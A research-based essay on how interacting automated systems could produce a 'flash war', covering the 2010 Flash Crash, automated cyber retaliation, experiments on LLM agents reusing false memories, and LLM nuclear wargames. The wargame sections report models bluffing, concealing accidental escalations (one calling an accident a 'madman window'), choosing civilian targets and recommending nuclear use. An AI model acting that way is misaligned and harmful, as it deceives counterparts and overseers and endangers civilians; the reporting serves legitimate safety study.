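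Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine leaders who show toughness by writing "red lines" into their drones' software. One violation triggers an automated response that crosses one of the other side's deeper red lines. Such scenarios can show that a flash war is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Simulated crises provide some evidence about what AI models choose to do, including the nuclear threats in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). But a deliberate threat is a different problem from a reaction that nobody had time to consider.

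### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to expect cascades in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He wrote about systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways operators can't foresee, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. He argued that in such systems small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, even if each failure was preventable. In the branching model, complexity makes r hard to know, and tight coupling shortens the time between rounds.

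Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Scharre recounts, the control room had about 2,000 alarms and some faulty indicators. The operators were supervising the plant throughout, but they couldn't tell what it was doing. They took eight minutes to discover that an emergency cooling valve was closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a pressure-relief valve was stuck open.

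Other researchers, who support what is called high-reliability theory, think good organisation can prevent most such accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes the study of military accidents as a debate between this theory and Perrow's. High-reliability theory's best-known case is the US aircraft carrier, where crews land jets on a short, crowded deck with few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, who studied carriers in the 1980s, credited constant training, overlapping checks and a rule that even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations.

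This is a serious reply to Perrow, but it may not apply to opposing AI systems. Carrier crews become reliable by practising the same task thousands of times and learning from each mistake, but nobody can rehearse against an enemy's secret software. The enemy also wants the system to fail, and Scharre lists false data, hacking and exploiting predictable behaviour among the ways an opponent might cause this.

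Overlapping checks also help less when one event can defeat all of them. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled twelve of the thirteen backup generators. Similarly, if an algorithm and a human reviewer rely on the same database, one error in it can mislead both.

*Machine Failing* traces military software accidents to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop systems. If this is right, some of the risk is avoidable, though better purchasing wouldn't reveal how an enemy's system will respond.

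### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented cascade between automated systems happened on the US stock market on May 6, 2010. Share indices were already down about 4% that day when they fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the cascade in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

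At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of that size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took about twenty minutes.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. At 2:41 they began reselling contracts, often to one another, which raised the trading volume. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had not yet absorbed its earlier orders. It was therefore reacting partly to activity its own selling had caused, much as a targeting agent might react to a radar that its own drone had triggered.

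Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), explained that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators gave much the same account. Altmann and Sauer mistakenly credit circuit breakers set up by the authorities, when the pause came from the exchange.

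Individual shares took longer to recover. Many trading firms' systems had paused when prices fell sharply, which was prudent for each firm but left few buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' 2:40 prices, some at a penny or less and some at $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled those trades that evening.

Experts still disagree about what caused the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records by Kirilenko and colleagues, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause it and traded as they had on the three previous days. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior CFTC official called him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders. Scharre reviews the dispute and finds broad agreement only that automated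 trading made the fall worse.

The finding that the fast traders behaved normally is not especially reassuring. If it is right, watching the same programs for three ordinary days would have given no warning of what happened on the fourth day.

### How far the comparison with war holds

The biggest difference between a market and a war is that an exchange can halt everyone's trading at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards. War has "no arbiter to call 'time out'", as Scharre puts it, and nobody can cancel a strike that has already killed people.

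The pause also worked because some longer-term buyers had their own views of what the shares were worth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these buyers eventually stepped in and pushed prices up. Stopping a military cascade would similarly need people with information from outside the systems that were reacting to each other. If both headquarters spent a pause looking at the same false picture, they could resume firing when it ended.

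Other differences limit cascades more in war than in trading. Traders can pass the same contract back and forth thousands of times in a few seconds, but a missile works only once, and crews need time to reload. Aircraft and ammunition also have to travel. A physical cascade can't keep r above 1 for long, because one side will run short of weapons or of targets within reach.

This limit is less comforting when the weapons are very destructive. Scharre's worst case is an autonomous weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. The limit also doesn't apply to the steps before a strike. Software can label buildings, redirect drones and raise alert levels almost as fast as it can trade, and officers may face dozens of linked proposals based on one mistake. The Flash Crash is therefore a better guide to what could happen inside a network of decision-support agents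 than to an exchange of missiles.

### Automatic response in cyber defence

Physical limits matter least in cyber operations, where software can copy an attack at almost no cost and deliver it in milliseconds. Defenders also have good reason to automate, since an intruder can spread through a network before an analyst has read the first alert. In 2016 remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote, Bob Work, then US deputy defence secretary, ruled out letting machines make lethal decisions but made an exception for things "that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare".

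Most automated defence stays within the defender's own network, where it might block an address or disconnect an infected computer. These actions can still cascade, because disconnecting one server may cause errors elsewhere that other programs classify as signs of an attack and respond to by disconnecting more machines. But the owner can usually find the fault and reconnect them.

Striking back automatically is much riskier because the program has to decide whom to strike, and attackers hide behind proxies and other people's computers. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two officers who teach at the Dutch defence academy, write in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) that identifying the attacker is often "complex, slow, and uncertain". They add that the speed of such operations can reduce human control. They are discussing attacks that people plan, which allow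 time for an investigation. An automatic counterattack would have to begin before an investigation could finish.

Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, told *Wired* in 2014 that the National Security Agency was working on a program called MonsterMind, which could block attacks and retaliate without human involvement. He objected that an attacker in one country could make an attack appear to come from another. A third party could therefore start a cascade between two states that had not attacked each other. Snowden's description is the main public source on the program, so the evidence about what the agency built is weak.

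The case for a flash war is strongest here, but it has limits too. A counterattack does little unless the defender already has a way into the other side's systems, and such access takes time to prepare. Victims can often restore their data from backups. The worst outcomes would come from attacks on systems that control something physical, or from a government that mistook the disruption for the start of a war.

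### Brakes, and the fear of being slower

Designers could cap the number of actions a system may take in a given time, for example by letting it redirect at most ten drones an hour. This limit would hold whatever the value of r, but it would also apply during a real mass attack, when the force most needs to act quickly.

A delay slows a cascade without lowering r. It helps only if someone uses the time to learn something. Five seconds was enough in 2010 because buyers had a rough idea of what American companies were worth, but finding out whether a building is a command post may take hours.

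Geographic limits reduce contact between opposing systems, since fewer of the other side's sensors will react to drones that stay far from a border. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement to keep swarms apart and rule out attacks on nuclear weapons, but expect states to refuse because they would lose too much military capability. Compliance would also be hard to check, since the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be a software setting that someone can change back minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer suggest putting secure recorders in weapons, which investigators could read after a suspected violation. These might deter cheating but could not stop a cascade in progress.

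Hotlines let leaders explain an accident, but the explanation helps only if the other side believes it. Scharre doubts that a call would have settled a Soviet false alarm in 1983, because the United States would have denied launching missiles whether or not it had done so. A call also takes minutes, so it could more plausibly prevent a second round of attacks than interrupt the first.

States could build some of the missing trust beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, to give states a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. Sharing this information might make a later claim of malfunction more believable, although states will be reluctant to reveal how their systems react.

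Automatic safeguards may have to operate often, as they have in markets. Scharre notes that more than 1,000 circuit breakers tripped on one day in August 2015. On 9 April 2025, after an announcement about a pause in tariffs, automatic safeguards interrupted trading in share-index futures several times, according to Interactive Brokers. An army with equally sensitive safeguards would have to accept many interruptions, most of them unnecessary. Safeguards can also interact badly, as they did in 2010, when many firms withdrew from the market at once. If a safety pause suddenly stopped one side's drones from transmitting, the other side might interpret the silence as preparation for an attack.

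The main objection is that each side fears being the slower one. Work warned that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. Scharre described the same pressure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that armed forces "have to go faster to keep up". Two rivals might both prefer that both systems wait, but neither may want to wait alone. Altmann, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), answers that "slow is good" when events threaten to get out of hand, and recommends a ban on autonomous weapons.

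The objection is strong for defence against incoming missiles, where a few seconds can decide whether a ship survives. It is weaker for most of what a decision-support system does. Suppose a force held each new label for ten minutes before other programs could act on it. This would not weaken its defence against incoming missiles, because its air defences handle those separately. The force might lose targets such as a launcher that moves every five minutes, and commanders would have to decide whether catching errors during the delay was worth losing those targets.

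## Experiments on AI agents that reuse their own conclusions

Researchers study how language-model agents treat their own earlier output by giving each agent a memory, a store of text that it adds to after one task and searches before the next. The model stays fixed, so researchers can change the store's contents and see how the agent's later answers change.

Xiong and colleagues reported in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) that when a new task resembles one in an agent's memory, the agent tends to do much the same as before, and so repeats its earlier mistakes. Experiments in 2026 examined how such mistakes persist and what removes them.

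### A faulty rule that produces its own evidence

An agent can store records or rules. A record lists what the agent did, what it observed and whether it succeeded. A rule is a conclusion the agent draws from its records, such as "mugs are never in cabinets". Rules are shorter than records and easier to apply to a new task, so many agents store them.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent could relearn a wrong rule after it is deleted. Suppose the agent has wrongly concluded that mugs are never in cabinets. It stops opening cabinets, so its records of later tasks never show a mug in one. If somebody deletes the rule, the records remain, and the agent may draw the same rule from them again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. A targeting agent with the rule that command posts have trucks outside could relearn its rule in the same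 way, since it would nominate only buildings with trucks and its records would contain no others.

They tested several kinds of memory on three sets of text-based tasks: household chores, online shopping and school science. Three open models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B) each went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks outside the training set. These are the final success rates, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set:

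| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with rules written for one task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Agents that stored only rules did better than agents without a memory in all nine combinations, so the "worse" in the paper's title applies mainly to the comparison with agents that keep records. Rules alone beat records alone in two cases, though by about one percentage point or less. For Gemma, adding rules to the records raised success from 48.0% to 51.3% in shopping and from 51.7% to 56.3% in science, where no other design did as well. For Llama-4-Scout, the same addition cut success in science from 20.0% to 7.2%.

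The most informative comparison is between two agents that wrote themselves fresh advice for a task. One discarded the advice afterwards and the other stored it for later use. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent that discarded its advice succeeded in 54.7% of household tasks, while the agent that stored it succeeded in 26.7%. The gap with the same model was 12.3 points in shopping. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap was 3.3 points in household tasks and 6.7 in shopping.

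Keeping conclusions was therefore harmful in all four of those tests, but this may not be because the agents reproduced their errors. An agent could also do badly because it keeps rereading an old rule that doesn't suit the new task, without deriving the rule again.

To test whether faulty rules lead to more faulty rules, Wang and colleagues traced which rules the agent had in view when it produced each record. They flagged a rule as suspect if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it had looked the rule up. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be suspect if they came from records made with a suspect rule in view. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

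Wang and colleagues stress that this is only an association. If some kinds of task are harder, both an earlier and a later rule about them will look suspect, even if both are correct. The researchers also lacked the number of rules in each group, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

A separate test on 30 tasks involving everyday apps measured the immediate effect of good and bad rules. The agent's success rate was 23% without rules, 40% with useful ones and 20% with wrong ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is a difference of one task, while the gain from useful rules is about five. These results are a reason to check rules before storing them. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule, success in shopping rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for the agent that kept only rules. But giving the screened rules to the agent that normally discarded its advice cut its success from 56.0% to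 44.0%, so a rule can evidently pass screening and still be wrong for the next task.

### One false record, and what else the agent can consult

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors, which gives stronger evidence about cause. Their agent built a memory from long conversations that included photographs, then answered questions about them. In one illustration, a record describes a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When later asked for photos of frangipani, the agent cites that record and returns the wallflower photo.

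In the main experiment, the researchers changed a fact in a record to a plausible false value, ran the rest of the conversation, and asked a question the agent had previously answered correctly. They also ran a control in which they only reordered the record's sentences, because any change to the text can alter a model's later output. Over 133 tests, the agent answered wrongly 45% of the time with the false value and 2% with the control, a rise of 43 percentage points. Deleting the fact instead caused a rise of 25 points.

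In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a false value, the agent cited the altered record as its evidence. An officer who clicked on such a citation would find a record that supports the answer. To establish provenance, the link therefore has to continue past the stored record to its original source, such as the drone footage, so that somebody can compare the two.

Jiang and colleagues then divided the cases by whether the agent had other evidence for the true fact. The false value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no such evidence, and by 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer.

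Part of that gap comes from how the researchers sorted the cases. They counted a case as having other evidence only if the agent still answered correctly just after the edit, before the rest of the conversation ran. If a true record existed but the agent believed the false one, they put the case in the group without other evidence. The figures therefore don't measure how often an agent that holds one true and one false record will choose the true one. They do show that an agent that had other evidence and could use it usually kept answering correctly.

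The other records protected the agent because they were independent of the false one. They came from different parts of the conversation or from the images themselves, and the researchers had not altered them. Three copies of the false record would not have protected the agent. Likewise, when a building's "command post" label has spread through several files, the repeated entries are not alternative evidence, however many there are.

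The agent was also poor at finding these errors itself. When Jiang and colleagues had the model look for faults in its own memory, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases with false values. When they told it that its answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the mistake to its reading of the records, since the record it had cited seemed to support the answer. They planted only one error at a time, and they expect that finding errors that appear throughout a memory will require "a signal from outside the memory".

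Self-checking did help with ordinary mistakes. A small, four-billion-parameter model applied the paper's repair method to its answers to 1,711 questions, with no information about which answers were right. It corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but changed 44 of the 1,244 correct ones to wrong answers.

### How long an error lasts

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed planted errors through 15-turn conversations. An error in an assistant's reply can return in two ways. The assistant may save it to memory, or the user may believe it and ask a follow-up question that assumes it is true. For example, a commander who reads a building's mistaken label, "command post", might ask which aircraft can reach the command post soonest, thereby repeating the error to the system as fact.

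The researchers ran each conversation in four versions, with the error entering through memory, the next question, both or neither. A larger model played the user. They tested two small open models and kept only conversations in which the error had reached the memory, which left 125 for Qwen2.5-7B and 120 for OLMo3-7B.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of replies containing the error was 58 percentage points higher one turn after it entered, but only 4 points higher after twelve turns. The error persisted longer in answers to direct questions about the fact than in ordinary conversation, so it could seem to have gone when the conversation had merely moved on to other subjects. For both models, the memory route generally had longer-lasting effects than the question route.

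Xiao and colleagues also tried repairing the damage a few turns later. Restoring only the conversation reduced the remaining effect by 27.5%, restoring only the memory reduced it by 70.2%, and restoring both reduced it by 98.3%. For a headquarters, restoring both would mean correcting the database and telling everyone who had already planned around the label. But the researchers had clean copies to restore because they had planted the errors themselves, while a headquarters would first have to find out which label was false.

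New observations don't always correct a memory either. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, studied agents that rewrite a summary of their progress after every step. In one run, an agent wrote in its summary that a metal pot contained an unknown substance and that the agent was in the bathroom. Its next observation showed that the pot was empty and the agent was in the kitchen. The agent corrected the room in its new summary but kept the false claim about the pot, and repeated it through several more observations of an empty pot. Later it recorded the wrong room again. Choi and colleagues picked this run afterwards as an example, so it shows only that this can happen.

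### Would keeping only records solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to store what happened and work out the conclusions afresh each time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this design had the best average results and used the fewest calls to the language model on average. A targeting system built this way would keep the footage and radio intercepts, and the agent would decide again whether the building looks like a command post each time somebody asks.

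A record can also contain an error. Xiao and colleagues compared a memory that the model continually rewrote with one that stored each exchange separately. A planted error gradually faded from the rewritten memory but stayed in the other, because nothing ever removed the entry that contained it. This comparison measured whether the error was still in the memory, not how often it affected a reply, so separate entries were not necessarily more harmful.

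The two results are easier to reconcile by looking at what each record describes. The entries that made the error persist were accurate transcripts of a conversation in which the assistant had said something false. Likewise, the log entry "at 02:00 the agent labelled the building a command post" may be accurate, but software that later searches the log could wrongly treat it as evidence that the building is a command post. Preventing this requires separating what a sensor recorded from what an agent said or did, and counting only the sensor records as evidence about the target.

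Even that separation would be incomplete because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, discarded advice can still affect later tasks through the actions it led to, much as a guess can determine where the drones fly.

Discarding conclusions also means losing correct ones that took effort to reach. An analyst who has established from a reliable source that a building is a bakery wouldn't want the system to lose that conclusion every morning. Wang and colleagues suggest studying when outside verification would justify keeping a conclusion. Under that approach, the system would keep the bakery identification and its source but discard the two o'clock guess.

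### Chains of agents that reduced errors

Passing work from agent to agent can also remove mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support, by comparing them with reference facts and asking a language model to judge them.

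In the three-agent chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, a separate measure, slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. When individual claims were tracked from one agent to the next, 54.6% of cases were corrections or improvements, 21.3% were errors that stayed unchanged and 7.3% were errors that got worse. In another 15.2%, the next agent deleted the claim or damaged correct content. Some of the improvement in the hallucination score therefore came from deleting claims, which in a target file could include a note that there is a school next door.

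The score also fell partly because different models gave the first and last answers. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always went third, so the last answer may have scored better because a different model wrote it. A further test varied the order of the models. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last, so it did better with earlier answers to work from, although the improvement was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

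A likely reason these chains corrected errors, whereas the agents with memories preserved them, is that each agent in the chain had another way to judge what it read. All three models had learned about DNA during training, so the second could recognise a false statement by the first. Training doesn't teach a model what a particular user's photograph showed, so an agent that has only the stored description has nothing to compare it with. The chain's agents also saw the original question, so they didn't have to rely on a predecessor's account of the task, and each chain started with nothing left over from the previous one.

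This explanation is an inference from the designs, because Jamshidi and colleagues didn't vary these features one at a time. But it fits the *MemDoctor* result, in which the false record did little harm when the agent had other usable evidence.

A building at the edge of a town is more like the photograph than like DNA, because a second agent may know from its training what command posts usually look like, but not who is in this building. An agent that gets only the first agent's summary can improve the wording and remove contradictions while leaving the central mistake in place. It may notice the bakery's sign if it can also open the drone footage.

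### From household tasks to targeting

The tasks in these experiments were much easier to score than targeting. An agent in a simulated household gets immediate feedback on whether the egg is on the table, and the agents that Wang and colleagues tested could use such feedback to decide how to use their records. A targeting agent may get little such feedback and so have less chance to discover that a stored rule is bad. The laboratory results could therefore understate the problem.

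Better models could reduce the harm from reusing their own conclusions. Most of these experiments used small open models, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. In the household tasks, Llama-4-Scout scored 28 points lower when it stored advice, while the more capable Qwen3-Coder-Next scored only 3 points lower, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Qwen3-Coder-Next was also already succeeding 96% of the time without stored advice, and in shopping, where both models had plenty of room to improve, it still lost 6.7 points.

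An enemy, unlike anyone in these experiments, would be trying to deceive the agents for an advantage and could choose which facts to falsify. The best choice would be a fact for which the other side has only one source, which is where a false value did the most damage in the *MemDoctor* tests.

### Knowing when to ask a person

An agent that recognised which of its conclusions were doubtful could pass them to an officer. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how well eight language models choose between acting and handing the decision to a person. They call the second option "escalating", a usage unrelated to the escalation of a conflict.

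Suppose the model is right with probability p. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. If it asks, the cost is the person's time. It should therefore ask whenever

p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as asking, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

The models predicted whether guests would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose either to act on it or to ask. The researchers gave the models a figure for how accurate such predictions usually were, then found the accuracy at which each model would ask half the time.

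That threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would ask more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models had a threshold of 81% and the smaller one 56%, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. A force that replaced one model with another could therefore change how many decisions reach its officers without changing any written rule.

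The researchers also tested the models without giving them the accuracy figure, and used each model's behaviour to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated on average only because underestimates of up to 38 points in some situations offset overestimates of up to 27 points in others.

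Instructions helped mainly when the model also used extended reasoning. Telling the smaller Qwen3.5 model that an error was four times as bad as asking raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. With both, GPT-5-mini's share rose from 64.7% to 87.1%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got better results still by training the smaller Qwen3.5 model to read the accuracy figure, calculate the expected penalty and then choose. It made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which they had left out of its training. But when they removed the accuracy figure, the model generated its own, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. Its share of correct choices then fell to between 48% and 68% when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking.

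A targeting agent could have the same problem with a number that its own software produced. In the earlier example, counting a single report three times raised the estimated chance of a launcher from 31% to 88%. If an error were five times as bad as stopping to ask, the agent should ask whenever its estimate is below 80%. It would therefore ask at 31% and act at 88%, although it had received no new evidence. Even an agent that perfectly weighed errors against asking would fail to ask, because double counting had pushed its estimate above the threshold.

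The cost formula also treats a question as settled once it goes to a person, since it counts only that person's time against asking. This was reasonable in the experiment, which defined the recorded human decision as the right answer. But an officer who sees only the agent's summary may be no better able to answer than the agent was.

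## Crisis simulations with AI models and with people

An agent that passes a decision to an officer will usually attach a recommendation. To find out what language models recommend when two states are close to war, researchers have them play wargames, structured exercises in which players make decisions in an invented conflict. Most of these games are about nuclear crises, which are very different from choosing a single building as a target, but they are still the main evidence on whether models lean towards force.

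### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published one of the most detailed of these simulations in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played against each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

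On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then said publicly what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice before making its own. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne numbered the options but showed the models only the descriptions.

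After each turn, the side that had taken the harsher action gained territory in proportion to how much harsher its action was. A side won outright if its lead became large enough. Otherwise, the side that was ahead at the end won.

Payne could measure bluffing because the simulation separated signals from actions. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of force, but in the middle of the escalation ladder, 70% of its actions were harsher than its signals. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall.

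### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne also built in accidents to represent technical faults, garbled orders and officers acting without permission. When a side took any action from the nuclear part of the ladder, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps harsher. The side that had moved learned of the change, but its rival saw only the harsher action.

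Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its rival that a move had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering it. Some described an advantage in keeping quiet. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents had created "a 'madman' window", since its rival might now think it escalated unpredictably.

The rivals treated the accidents as intended. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne sees this as the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining what others do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. A simpler explanation may be that most such moves were deliberate, although the rivals should still have allowed for an accident. By the rates Payne reports, the models' actions went well beyond their signals roughly 100 times in the tournament, more than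 twice the number of accidents.

Accidents also caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and battlefield strikes in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on cities. Gemini chose the third.

To outside observers, a real strike that resulted from a circular inference would look like one a leader had ordered. The force responsible might also take longer to explain the strike than Payne's models would have needed to explain an accidental move, because its headquarters would first have to discover the software's mistake. The models had immediate information that a move was an accident.

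### Deadlines, and the moves nobody made

Nine of the games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It reached the limited nuclear strike step or higher in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In the last turn of one game, when it was behind on territory, it wrote in its reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover".

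The deadline in this game set a final turn but left the models as much time to think as before. Nobody could retaliate after that turn, and the side that was behind was certain to lose, so a last-minute attack was good play. The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, one of which included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of the scenario. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would answer an officer who needs a reply in thirty seconds, and better evidence that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another.

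Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models used none of them in about 650 moves. The mildest action they took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which happened 45 times. Rivals seldom backed down in response to force, de-escalating after only 4 of 28 moves at the level of a limited nuclear strike or above.

Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may also have discouraged concessions, because a side lost territory and moved closer to defeat if it pulled back while its rival pressed on, and the rules gave it little in return.

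### What the 95% measures

Accounts of the study often quote a figure of 95%, but they differ on what it measures. The technology site TechSpot reported that at least one side chose to deploy tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's own notice, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to nuclear signalling in its headline, but then quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use".

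In each of the 21 games in Payne's paper, at least one side made nuclear signals, and in 20 of them both sides did. In 20 games, at least one side reached the step called "Limited Nuclear Use" or a higher one, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The second count can include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, because two of the steps above limited nuclear use are threats. In one, a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and in the other it gives a last warning. A side that jumped straight to either step would be counted. Payne mentions that states made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, but he doesn't record whether a strike followed later in those games. If there were no other such cases, at least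 one side used a nuclear weapon in 17 to 20 of the 21 games (81% to 95%).

The figure also counts games, and a long game gives players many chances to use nuclear weapons. With two players and an average of almost 16 turns, each game had about 31 decisions. If players chose nuclear use in 2% of their decisions, independently of one another, 47% of games would include it.

### One question, asked five times

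In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, examined single answers instead of whole games. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about acquiring nuclear weapons, stopping others from acquiring them, and arms control. They varied which real country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

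In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options made up between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers.

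The answers were often unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this for 42% of prompts, and those prompts produced 78% of its nuclear answers.

An officer who asks a model once can't tell whether the reply is typical of it. Asking five times would help, although five matching replies would still come from one model. A consistent model isn't necessarily restrained. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

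Changing the country that the models advised made a larger difference than changing the wording. The average rate of nuclear options was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling this bias, because states do have different nuclear doctrines and some of the models cited these doctrines. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

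### Targets, and a world that a model describes

In the first well-known simulations of this type, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback, a method that rewards a model for giving the kinds of answers people prefer. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, summarised the study in a policy brief.

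In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted this kind of simulation to the choice of targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 went through 90 simulated crises set in three regions of the world. Drinkall recorded how often they chose civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid, and scored the civilian casualties their choices implied.

All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini ordered 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a model that seemed acceptable at the start of a crisis might not have remained acceptable.

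One reason tolerance for harm rises could be a feedback loop in the simulations. In Rivera and colleagues' design, a language model summarises events at the end of each day, and the countries choose their next actions from that summary. Drinkall also prompts a "world model" every day. A summary that made the situation sound slightly worse than it was could lead to harsher actions, which the next summary would then report as facts. But tolerance for harm could also rise because the conflict had become more intense. Comparing these runs with runs in which an ordinary program listed the day's actions without interpreting them would help separate the two explanations.

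### Turning escalation down

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame to see whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and added short instructions to the prompt. They ran each version ten times. Actions scored from −2 points for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

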